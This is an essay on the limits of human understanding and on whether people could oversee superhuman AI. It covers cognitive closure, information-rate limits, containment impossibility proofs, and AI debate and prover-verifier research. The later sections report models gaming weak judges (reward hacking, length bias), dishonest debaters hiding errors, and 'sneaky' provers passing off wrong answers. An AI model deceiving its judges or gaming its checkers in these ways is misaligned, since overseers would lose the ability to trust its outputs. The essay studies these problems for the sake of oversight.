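Philosophers and scientists have argued about the limits of human understanding for decades, but usually in relation to consciousness or the ultimate laws of nature. Only some of their arguments apply to systems that people can simulate.

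### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which people could solve, and mysteries, which they never could because of the kind of mind they have. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn described this limit as cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that property or theory. Dogs, for example, will never have the concept of an electron.

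Not knowing something is different from being closed to it. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) don't count our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe as closure, because an alien with a far better mind couldn't observe it either. They also exclude questions that people never answer for lack of time or money.

McGinn's main example is how brains produce consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain is responsible. He argues that people can make sense of complicated things only by working out how simple parts combine according to laws, and that this way of thinking can't explain how parts of the brain produce consciousness. He concludes that people can never understand the property, even though it isn't supernatural.

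McGinn's argument is weakest in its claim that our way of thinking can't explain consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry point out that he supports this mostly by appealing to how baffling the question feels, and that he hardly discusses research on the brain. People once found it just as hard to believe that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill them.

Vlerick and Boudry also distinguish having an accurate theory from grasping it intuitively. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, often described as being in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to picture this, but physicists can still use the theory to describe accurately how such particles behave. *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues instead that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it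 makes sense, and that most of them don't understand it.

I think Vlerick and Boudry are closer to the truth, at least on the working definition of understanding. A student can learn the basics of quantum mechanics in a year or two, and can then work out why one material makes a good laser and another doesn't. Physicists agree about what the theory predicts and how to use it, even though they disagree about what it implies about reality.

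However, an accurate theory could be too long for anyone to use. A correct theory of the drug-dosing program that filled a million books would be useless to a doctor. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction therefore weakens McGinn's case for the strong claim but leaves the middle claim open. They also say that they have only refuted his argument, and have not shown that nothing is closed to the human mind.

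### Chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers

The astronomer Martin Rees argues that, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, there may be aspects of reality that human brains can't understand. In a 2017 essay, he suggested that people might first reach such limits when they try to understand very complex systems, such as their own brains.

The comparison with chimpanzees makes a limit seem plausible, but it doesn't show that there is one. Chimpanzees can't read a textbook, write down a calculation or ask what an electron is. People can do all these things, even with subjects that nobody had thought of a century ago. We can't tell from chimpanzees whether the step from minds without language to minds with it is the only one of its kind, or whether there are further steps above us.

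David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tries to turn the comparison into a probability. As Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, points out, we can be sure that every other species lacks some ability it would need to understand reality fully, because none of them could follow our science. We can't judge our own case directly. But Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for guessing the next case from earlier ones, says that if something has been true in all n cases so far, the probability that it is true in the next one is

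(n + 1)/(n + 2).

With a billion other species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

Wolpert calls this argument crude. The same rule would give odds of a billion to one against humans being able to do long division, since no other species can. The rule works only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, and humans differ from other species in exactly the abilities the argument is about.

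His argument from the brain's energy use is better. Gram for gram, the brain uses more energy than almost any other organ, so natural selection tends to remove mental abilities whose benefits don't justify the energy they use. If a complete science requires an ability that was useless to hunter-gatherers and isn't a side effect of a useful one, we should expect humans not to have it.

The conclusion follows, but nobody knows whether any such ability exists. Abilities that evolved for one purpose can also turn out to be useful for very different ones. People can do quantum mechanics and prove the theorems of modern mathematics, though no one on the savannah needed to do either. Wolpert discusses this puzzle himself, and suggests that tools and culture may have extended our original abilities by building on each other. He doubts that they have given us any wholly new ones.

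### The form of human mathematics

Wolpert's most unusual argument is that there may be aspects of reality that no string of symbols can express and that people can't even conceive of. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, and physics depends on this mathematics. Human language has the same form, and it developed for everyday purposes such as talking around a campfire. Wolpert argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this form were exactly what we need to describe everything that exists. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also believe that scent trails could describe everything.

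Wolpert's claim is hard to dispute because he hedges it with "may", and he admits that we can't definitely answer the question either way. He also notes that his essay is a string of symbols, so by his own argument it may be incomplete.

The argument has little force for behaviour that a computer can simulate. A computer program is a finite string of symbols, and so is a list of a neural network's weights. A record of everything the program does in an hour is a longer string. Human symbols can therefore express anything that a digital computer can do, though perhaps not briefly. An AI running on such a computer would also be limited to finite strings, however clever it was.

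Wolpert also uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A stronger set can prove some of those statements but leaves others unprovable, so there is always a more powerful system than any people use. But the same limit applies to machines, so the theorem doesn't show that they can understand more than humans.

### What psychologists have measured

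Wolpert writes that people can't hold more than seven objects in mind at once. That number comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that prevented people from rehearsing items or combining them into groups, and concluded that the true limit is about four. In one experiment, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people some coloured squares for a tenth of a second. About a second later they showed the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed. People could almost always tell whether a colour had changed when there were up to three squares, but did worse and worse as the number rose from four to twelve.

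An item can contain a lot, though. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and two colleagues described a student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. A keen runner, he turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became a good time for a mile. When the researchers gave him letters, he could remember only about six. Practice had let him fit more into each item, but apparently hadn't increased the number of items he could hold.

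A related limit is the number of things a person can consider together when each one changes the effect of the others. In 2005 Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested this with bar charts. A chart might show that a drug works better than a placebo, but that how much it helps depends on the patient's age, and that the effect of age depends on the dose. People experienced in reading data had to complete a description of each chart. They became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

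Halford and his colleagues chose these problems because people couldn't solve them one part at a time, which is how they usually handle complicated problems. The participants also had little time to get used to any one chart. Someone who has worked with a system for years can treat several variables as one, as the runner did with his digits, and so may still be able to understand a system with five variables. The result also suggests why tangled designs, in which everything affects everything else, are so much harder to understand than modular ones.

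### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how fast people take in and act on information. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A very good typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

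2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down dramatically if they have to copy random letters.

Other activities give similar figures. One memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so he took in 226 bits, or about 18 a second. Another memorised 1,467 random zeros and ones in five minutes, which is about 5 bits a second. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's table are between 28 and 50 bits a second, for reading, speaking and recognising objects. The senses collect roughly a billion bits a second.

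The figure depends on which brain processes are counted. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The distinction matters if some understanding is also unconscious, as a chess grandmaster's feel for a position may be. In reply to a similar objection, Zheng and Meister say that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how large amounts of information could enter the brain without passing through perception.

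At 10 bits a second, for 16 hours a day, a person takes in

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 80 ≈ 17 billion bits

in eighty years. A neural network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits. Someone who did nothing else would therefore need nearly a thousand lifetimes to read it. The brain might have room for all of it, since Zheng and Meister put the most that its connections could store at about 50 terabytes and the network would take up only 2. The difficulty would be getting it in.

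A reading time of a thousand lifetimes supports only the weak claim of a limit on understanding, because a much shorter account of the network may exist. The weights of the network that learned clock arithmetic, at 16 bits each, would take about 90 hours to read, and the reader would probably understand the network no better afterwards. The explanation in terms of angles takes only a few minutes.

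At about one bit per character, the seventeen billion bits a person can read in a lifetime amount to more than 30,000 books of half a million characters each. A person's total intake therefore seems less of an obstacle than how little they can keep in mind while they work something out.

### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, accepts that people have limited speed and memory but denies that this makes any explanation impossible for them to understand. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that brains are universal computers, so they can run any program given enough time and memory. He says technology can provide more of both, and if somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He concludes that people can understand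 anything that an alien or an AI can.

Rees might object that an alien could have a part of its brain for some concept we lack. Deutsch replies that such a part could only receive signals, compute something and send other signals. An artificial device could do the same computation, and surgeons could connect it to a human brain.

One objection is that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. A brain with too little memory to hold an explanation couldn't understand it, while a brain with more memory might. Deutsch answers that people can add memory, as they already do with pencil and paper. A finite universe would limit how much anyone could ever compute, but he doesn't count this as a limit on human minds in particular.

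A mind may be harder to extend than a computer, however. A notebook can hold any amount of information, but the reader still has to take it in at the usual rate and think about only a few items at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that even a person with a computer wired into their brain would communicate with it at about 10 bits a second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can overcome the limit on conscious thought, although he said that nobody really knows why the limit exists. If they are right, Deutsch's plan would require changing how people think, not just giving them more storage.

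A more serious objection is that running a program is different from understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write suitable answers without understanding a word. Similarly, a patient person could work through the dosing program by hand and learn nothing about when it will go wrong. The brain's universality therefore shows only that people can simulate whatever a computer can.

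The software part of Deutsch's argument is that a mind is itself a program, so one brain could in principle run another's. He guesses that someone could put a human mind into an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks this would be highly immoral. But most of us would say that the changes had replaced the ape's mind with a human one, not that the ape had come to understand quantum theory.

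The same is true of people. If the tools in the strong claim include rebuilding a person's brain until it works like an alien's, the claim is almost certainly false, because the rebuilt person could understand whatever the alien does. If they include only things that leave the mind much as it was, such as books, teachers and computers, Deutsch's argument doesn't settle whether the claim is true. I think this narrower meaning of "tools" is more useful, since a doctor who wants to understand the dosing program wants to do so without having their brain rebuilt.

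Patel objected that people differ greatly in what they manage to learn. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults fell into a group that struggles with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that, apart from people with brain damage, the differences come from culture, earlier learning and what people want. When his relatives were forced to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar scores on intelligence tests. Deutsch suggested that both families might be responding to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. That is possible, but he couldn't name the trait.

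These differences are evidence against the idea that any healthy person could learn anything, but they give little support to the strong claim, which is true only if there is something no human could learn.

Deutsch also considers what would happen if the laws of physics contained a function that no algorithm could compute. He says people could name the function and study its properties, even though they couldn't calculate its values. Mathematicians have treated rule 30 in much the same way.

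He admits that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems have solutions. His main defence, which seems fair, is that anyone who says something is beyond understanding should explain why. Rees's comparison with chimpanzees doesn't explain why, and neither does the fact that nobody has understood something so far. A proof that some behaviour has no short and quick account would at least explain why the middle claim was true of that behaviour.

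### Notation, diagrams and software

People rarely try to understand anything difficult with their brains alone. Vlerick (2014) argues in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that we can't infer what a mind with help can do from the limits of the unaided mind. For example, a good diagram can make an obscure calculation obvious.

In the ninth century, the mathematician al-Khwarizmi asked which number, when you square it and add ten times the number itself, gives 39. In modern notation, this is

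x² + 10x = 39.

He drew a square with sides of length x, then added a rectangle 5 wide and x long to each of two neighbouring sides. The total area is x² + 10x, so it must be 39. The shape is a larger square with a 5 by 5 corner missing. Filling in the corner adds 25 and makes the total area 64, so the larger square has sides of 8, and x must be 3.

Anyone who has drawn this once can solve every equation of the same kind and see why the method works. The diagram leaves the reader with less to remember, because they can look at each piece when they need it. Algebra reduces the load further, since a symbol can stand for something complicated that the reader doesn't have to think about at that moment. Both help people stay within the limit of about four items.

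Software can do this on a much larger scale. The gravitational-wave physicists used it to remove parts of a detector and see what changed. A doctor could use a program to find the measurements that most affected a patient's dose, or to find similar patients whose dose was very different.

But these tools work best when a person can look at a few pieces at a time. Suppose the right dose depends on fifty measurements, and the effect of each one depends on all the others. The doctor could look at a graph for each of the 1,225 pairs of measurements and still not know what all fifty do together. She could run the software to get the dose, but she would again be simulating the program without understanding it.

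### Can a group understand what no member does?

No single engineer understands every part of a large passenger aircraft. The person who designed the landing gear may know little about the navigation software. But together, the manufacturer's engineers can predict how the aircraft will behave, work out why something failed and change the design. By the working definition, they seem, as a group, to understand the aircraft.

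The philosopher John Hardwig discussed a similar case in 1985. A physics paper about the lifetime of certain particles had 99 authors, and none of them could have done the whole experiment. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something while relying on others for most of the evidence, or the group knows it and no individual does. Either way, the physicists had learned something that none of them could have learned alone.

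Groups are therefore a good reason to doubt the strong claim even if the middle one is true. But dividing the work suits aircraft because each specialist can give the others a short summary. The people who design the wings need to know the engines' weight, thrust and a few other facts, but not how the engines work. If a system doesn't divide up like this, more people may not help much. Suppose a thousand people had each spent a lifetime learning a different part of a huge network, and could answer a question only by combining everything they knew. If every pair talked for ten minutes, each person would spend about four working weeks in conversation. Ten minutes of ordinary speech carries about 8,000 bits, so in each conversation a speaker could pass on less than a two-millionth of the 17 billion bits she had learned.

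Mathematicians can also collectively lose their understanding of a proof. One of the largest proofs in mathematics classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a type of symmetry. Each of these groups belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. That result takes only a few lines to state, but the proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein, one of the project's leaders, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but experts later realised that one part had never been finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. Very few people have ever understood the whole proof, and a small team has spent decades writing a shorter version, partly because the mathematicians who know the original are growing old.

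## Could people understand what a superhuman AI does?

A superhuman AI would outdo the best people at nearly every mental task, but some things about it could be much easier to understand than others. People might want to understand its goals, its plans, its results or (as interpretability researchers do) its inner workings. Suppose a hospital asks such an AI for a drug against an infection that nothing else cures. The AI's plan is a molecule and the way that molecule should act in the body. The result is whether patients recover, which a nurse can see without understanding the plan. The doctors asked the AI to cure the patients, but they can't be sure that this is its goal.

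A chess player can understand an opponent's goal but not its plans. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, its programmers knew that it would try to win, but not where it would move. *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Yet a spectator who knew how strong Deep Blue was could sensibly bet on the result.

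Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, collects other things that people might predict about a much smarter mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that people could use economics to partly predict how independent AIs would compete with each other. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests ruling out anything that would break the laws of physics. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

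### Rich domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a smarter agent has far more ways to surprise people in the real world than on a chessboard. He calls a domain rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to find the best strategies, and if what people know about it doesn't let them rule much out. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can hold a perfect player to a draw. A real chess game is much richer than the game its rules define, because a player could also bribe the referee, drug the opponent or move a piece while nobody is looking.

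In a rich domain, an agent may win by means that people wouldn't recognise as winning even if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky calls this strong uncontainability. His example is someone in the tenth century who wants to cool a house. They might think of diverting a stream through the living room, and would certainly see the point if somebody else suggested it. But they couldn't tell from an exact drawing of an air conditioner that it would work. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the room. Nobody in the tenth century knew that pressure and temperature are connected in this way.

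The main argument that we are in the same position is historical. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as we do, and a thousand years of science produced the whole gap between us. It would be odd if we were the first generation with no important facts left to discover. But people understand some domains well. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely and know why they hold, so they can be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals. Yudkowsky makes the cautious claim that people should allow at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence with more than the narrowest options has strategies they can't foresee.

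Yudkowsky's definition of strong uncontainability says that people would fail to recognise the strategy unless someone told them further facts. In the air conditioner example, a teacher from our time could explain the main fact in an afternoon with a bicycle pump, which gets warm when you use it. Strong uncontainability is therefore a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't support the strong claim that there are things people couldn't understand after any amount of teaching. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a superintelligence would have methods that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work.

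### Proofs of impossibility

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that people could never predict, understand or control a superhuman AI. One of them, Yampolskiy, argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so he concludes that no person could predict its decisions accurately.

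At most, this proof shows that nobody could predict all of the AI's decisions unaided. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, and someone with a copy of a program can predict what it will do by running it. The proof also does not show whether people can understand a decision afterwards, as grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's moves.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions cannot have an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a bank whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. A list of all the facts and their weights would be accurate but useless. The bank could instead give only the two most important facts, which would be clear but inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the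 decision. He also uses the counting argument from compression theory.

The counting argument shows that incompressible strings exist, but not that an AI's decisions are among them. A short explanation of a single decision can also be completely accurate. Suppose the network adds up points and approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant loses 50 points for having no income and 50 for three missed payments, and the other 98 facts about her could add at most 60 points in total. The bank can accurately say that it refused her because of those two facts, since nothing else about her could have changed the decision. Another applicant, who scored just below zero after dozens of small additions and subtractions, might have no such explanation. Yampolskiy's worry is reasonable in the second case, but it depends on the details and doesn't follow from a general theorem.

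His other arguments are weaker. He treats an explanation as a kind of proof and, like Wolpert, cites Gödel's theorem, but the theorem limits machines as much as people. He also predicts that people could not understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against each other and don't measure how hard a concept is.

The best-known impossibility claim comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which argues that nobody could guarantee to contain a superintelligence. Containment is taken to require a checker that can determine, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. For any program T, someone could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. Running T is harmless in itself, so the new program harms people exactly when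 T stops. A perfect checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument assumes that a superintelligence could run any program.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every possible program. A hospital could use a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know", and refuse to run any program the checker didn't clear. The hospital would reject some harmless programs, but the halting problem doesn't prevent it from stopping all the harmful ones.

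People can also build a program so that it is easy to check. Suppose the last part of a dosing program replaces any dose above 10 milligrams with 10, and a timer switches the program off if it takes longer than a second. Anyone can see that it will never recommend more than 10 milligrams, even if the rest of the program is a billion weights that nobody understands. Engineers already prove such facts about restricted programs. Alfonseca and colleagues give train scheduling as an example, but they argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty, where its input is the state of the world.

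They are right that a limit on the dose doesn't guarantee the patient's health, because 10 milligrams might still harm someone with failing kidneys. But this difficulty comes from the complexity of bodies and the vagueness of "harm", and would remain even if somebody could solve the halting problem. In their comparison with Busy Beavers, they noted in 2016 that about 40 five-state machines had resisted every attempt to show whether they halt, but the Busy Beaver Challenge had settled all of them by 2024.

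### Checking an answer is often easier than finding it

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that the number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, using a method that doesn't reveal what it can be divided by. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found the factors in 1903:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

According to a well-known story, finding the factors took him three years of Sundays. Trying each prime number in turn would take more than ten million divisions to reach the smaller factor. But a schoolchild could check the answer with one long multiplication, which takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition.

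The two factors are a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone check an answer with far less work than it took to find. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that many problems have answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. If a superhuman AI supplied a certificate with its answer, people could rely on the answer without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the certificate.

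Many answers don't have anything so compact. As Yampolskiy says, a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But a complete justification has to cover every possible defence. If the opponent has just three sensible replies on each of the 11 moves before the last, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play to check. The number grows so quickly that a complete justification of a longer plan could be too long for anyone to read.

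### Debate between AI systems

A human judge can avoid checking every possible line of argument by letting an opposing AI choose one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two equally strong AIs argue about a question in front of a human, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. A beginner at Go can't tell from the board whether a move suggested by AlphaZero is good, but if a second copy of AlphaZero plays against it until the game ends, the beginner can count the score. The best move depends on the whole tree of possible games, and a single game between strong players is evidence about that tree. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested separately for each kind of question.

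Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question the judge couldn't work out. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose an AI called Alice claims there are 26. She must then say how many are below 50. She truthfully answers 15, which leaves 11 in the upper half. Her opponent, Bob, knows there are only 10 and challenges that half. Alice has to divide it again, and Bob again picks the part where she is lying. Eventually she has to claim that one particular number is prime, perhaps 91. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

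The judge only had to add, subtract and test one number. Each round halves the range, so about 333 rounds would be enough to cover all numbers with up to a hundred digits. The same method works for a computer program. If Alice and Bob disagree about what the dosing program will output after a billion steps, Alice states the contents of the program's memory halfway through, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about only a single step, which the judge can check.

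Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a neural network, had to identify handwritten digits from only six dots of each picture. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the dots were random. When two programs argued for different digits and took turns to reveal dots, the judge sided with the honest program for 88.9 per cent of the pictures.

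But a judge can reach the right verdict without understanding much. At the end of the prime-counting debate, the judge understands why 91 isn't prime, but not why there are 25 primes below 100. Irving and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long and narrow the dispute to one logical step in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The judge can see that the step follows from the statements before it without knowing what most of the words mean.

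In a talk titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman described a more demanding hope, that people will rely on an AI's answer only when a human has fully understood why it is correct. The prime-counting debate gives people a reason to believe the answer without that full understanding, just as evidence can give them a reason to trust a simulation. Similarly, a doctor who has watched Alice and Bob argue about one patient's dose still can't predict the dose for the next patient.

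### Errors that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. He wouldn't know this for numbers of up to a hundred digits, because the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting those primes takes roughly 10⁵⁰ steps, too many for either AI. Alice could invent a total, and Bob could be almost certain that it was wrong without knowing which half contained the error. If he guessed at every round, his chance of following the error to the end could be as low as one in 2³³³.

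Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debates. A dishonest debater divides an easy question into very hard ones, and an honest opponent can't find the flaw even when both sides know there is one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that an AI is safe, lists the absence of such arguments as one of its assumptions.

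One way to avoid the problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when it has a short form that another AI can judge. This would be a version of the middle claim in which a short account exists but only an AI can use it.

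*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules instead. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, she can't show that Bob's doubts are mistaken, and he wins. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average without much more computing power than Alice.

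The cost is that Alice can lose with a correct argument. Suppose her claim needs all of 100 independent steps to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99 per cent. Together they come to only 37 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee victory to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. (An early version of their own proof defined stability wrongly, and three of them later found and fixed the mistake.)

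*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules with a stronger guarantee. Suppose a claim about statistics is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers don't. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, her argument fails if just one of them doesn't, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can win by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

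The papers may depend on further papers. If each depends on 99 others, through five levels, there would be about 9.5 billion items at the bottom. Bob's chance of following a lie all the way down is at least one in 1,024 (4⁵), so repeating the debate about 5,000 times would almost certainly expose it. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better if they can use only the judge's answers to separate questions.

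This result suggests which kinds of superhuman reasoning people could check. Arguments that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence are the easiest, because an error has to be widespread to matter, and a random check will probably find it. Ordinary mathematical proofs are the hardest to check this way, because one false step in ten thousand can ruin them. Lean can catch such a step, but nobody can write an argument about whether a drug is safe entirely in Lean. The tangled designs that people find hardest to understand would probably also be the hardest to debate, if the case for their safety depended on every detail at once.

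### Tests with people and with weaker models

Real judges also have prejudices, which these theorems don't account for. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. They chose again after seeing two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the statements, with three short turns each. The proportion of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, the proportion stayed at about half.

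These results favour debate but are less impressive than they sound. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group started out worse than chance, so its accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only made people unsure enough to guess. After the debate, it was still only a little more accurate than guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate hadn't covered, which is closer to a test of understanding. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

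In another experiment, the accuracy of groups of people who cast weighted votes rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Weaker AI judges improved much less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. This inconsistency matters because people don't have time to judge every debate, and developers would like weaker models to judge most of them.

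In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they also trained the model to criticise solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 without it, compared with 77.3 when an answer key replaced the judge.

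The critic could write at most 150 words, however. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The limit prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also stops the critic from explaining difficult points properly. An AI can therefore mislead a judge even when all its arguments are about one small sum, and a human judging a superhuman debater would presumably have weaknesses that nobody has discovered yet.

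*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that people who use an AI today typically review one model's answer alone, without a debate. It also reports earlier experiments in which judges made more mistakes with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate.

### Questions that a debate can't settle

Some truths probably have neither a short certificate nor a short debate. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied a version of chess on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. They proved that the time any program needs to work out who will win can grow exponentially with the size of the board. If every winning position had a reasonably short certificate, so would the answers to many other very hard problems. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

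The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because the board has only one size, but the checkmate that takes 549 moves illustrates the problem. If two perfect players stopped after 100 moves, the judge would have no idea who was winning. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should be able to claim that a game will last too long to settle, then prove it by surviving 100 moves. The judge would at least learn that the question was too hard for the debate, which is much better than being misled.

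A debate also can't supply facts that the judge has no way to check, such as whether a coin landed heads when nobody shows the judge the coin. If the hospital's AI claims that its new molecule won't damage the liver, and Bob disagrees, they may narrow the dispute to how one protein behaves in liver cells, but someone then has to do the experiment. For the tenth-century householder, a debate about the air conditioner would similarly come down to whether squeezed air gets hot. That takes a minute to test with a pump, but finding out whether a drug causes cancer might take twenty years. Rich domains are therefore most dangerous where the deciding test is slow, or where it requires carrying out the plan.

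Chance causes a further difficulty, because halving a simulation works only if each step has one correct outcome. If Alice is describing an epidemic that depends partly on luck, she can choose lucky or unlucky events that are each plausible on their own but lead to an extremely unlikely final outcome. Irving and colleagues knew of no natural way to prevent this. Chaos would also limit how far ahead the AI could forecast such an epidemic.

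### AI systems as teachers

A superhuman AI might also be a superhuman teacher. It could try thousands of explanations, adapt them to one student and answer as many questions as the student has. But an explanation can be easy to follow and still misrepresent the real reasons for what the AI does. Yampolskiy compares the gap between people and a superintelligence to that between a child and a parent explaining where babies come from. The parent might say that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings them. A five-year-old can follow both answers, but only the first is a simplified version of the truth that the child can later build on.

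Researchers have trained models to give answers that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the checker, would accept. The large model had to write correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. As the training went on, people given little time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a checker. They also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same kind of training can make a model better at explaining correct answers or at passing off wrong ones.

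The models that learned to be clear gave fewer correct answers than models trained only to be correct, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. This partly supports Yampolskiy's warning that an AI limited to explainable decisions would sometimes make worse ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid the tax by using two models. One solves the problem as well as it can, and the other translates the solution into a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer.

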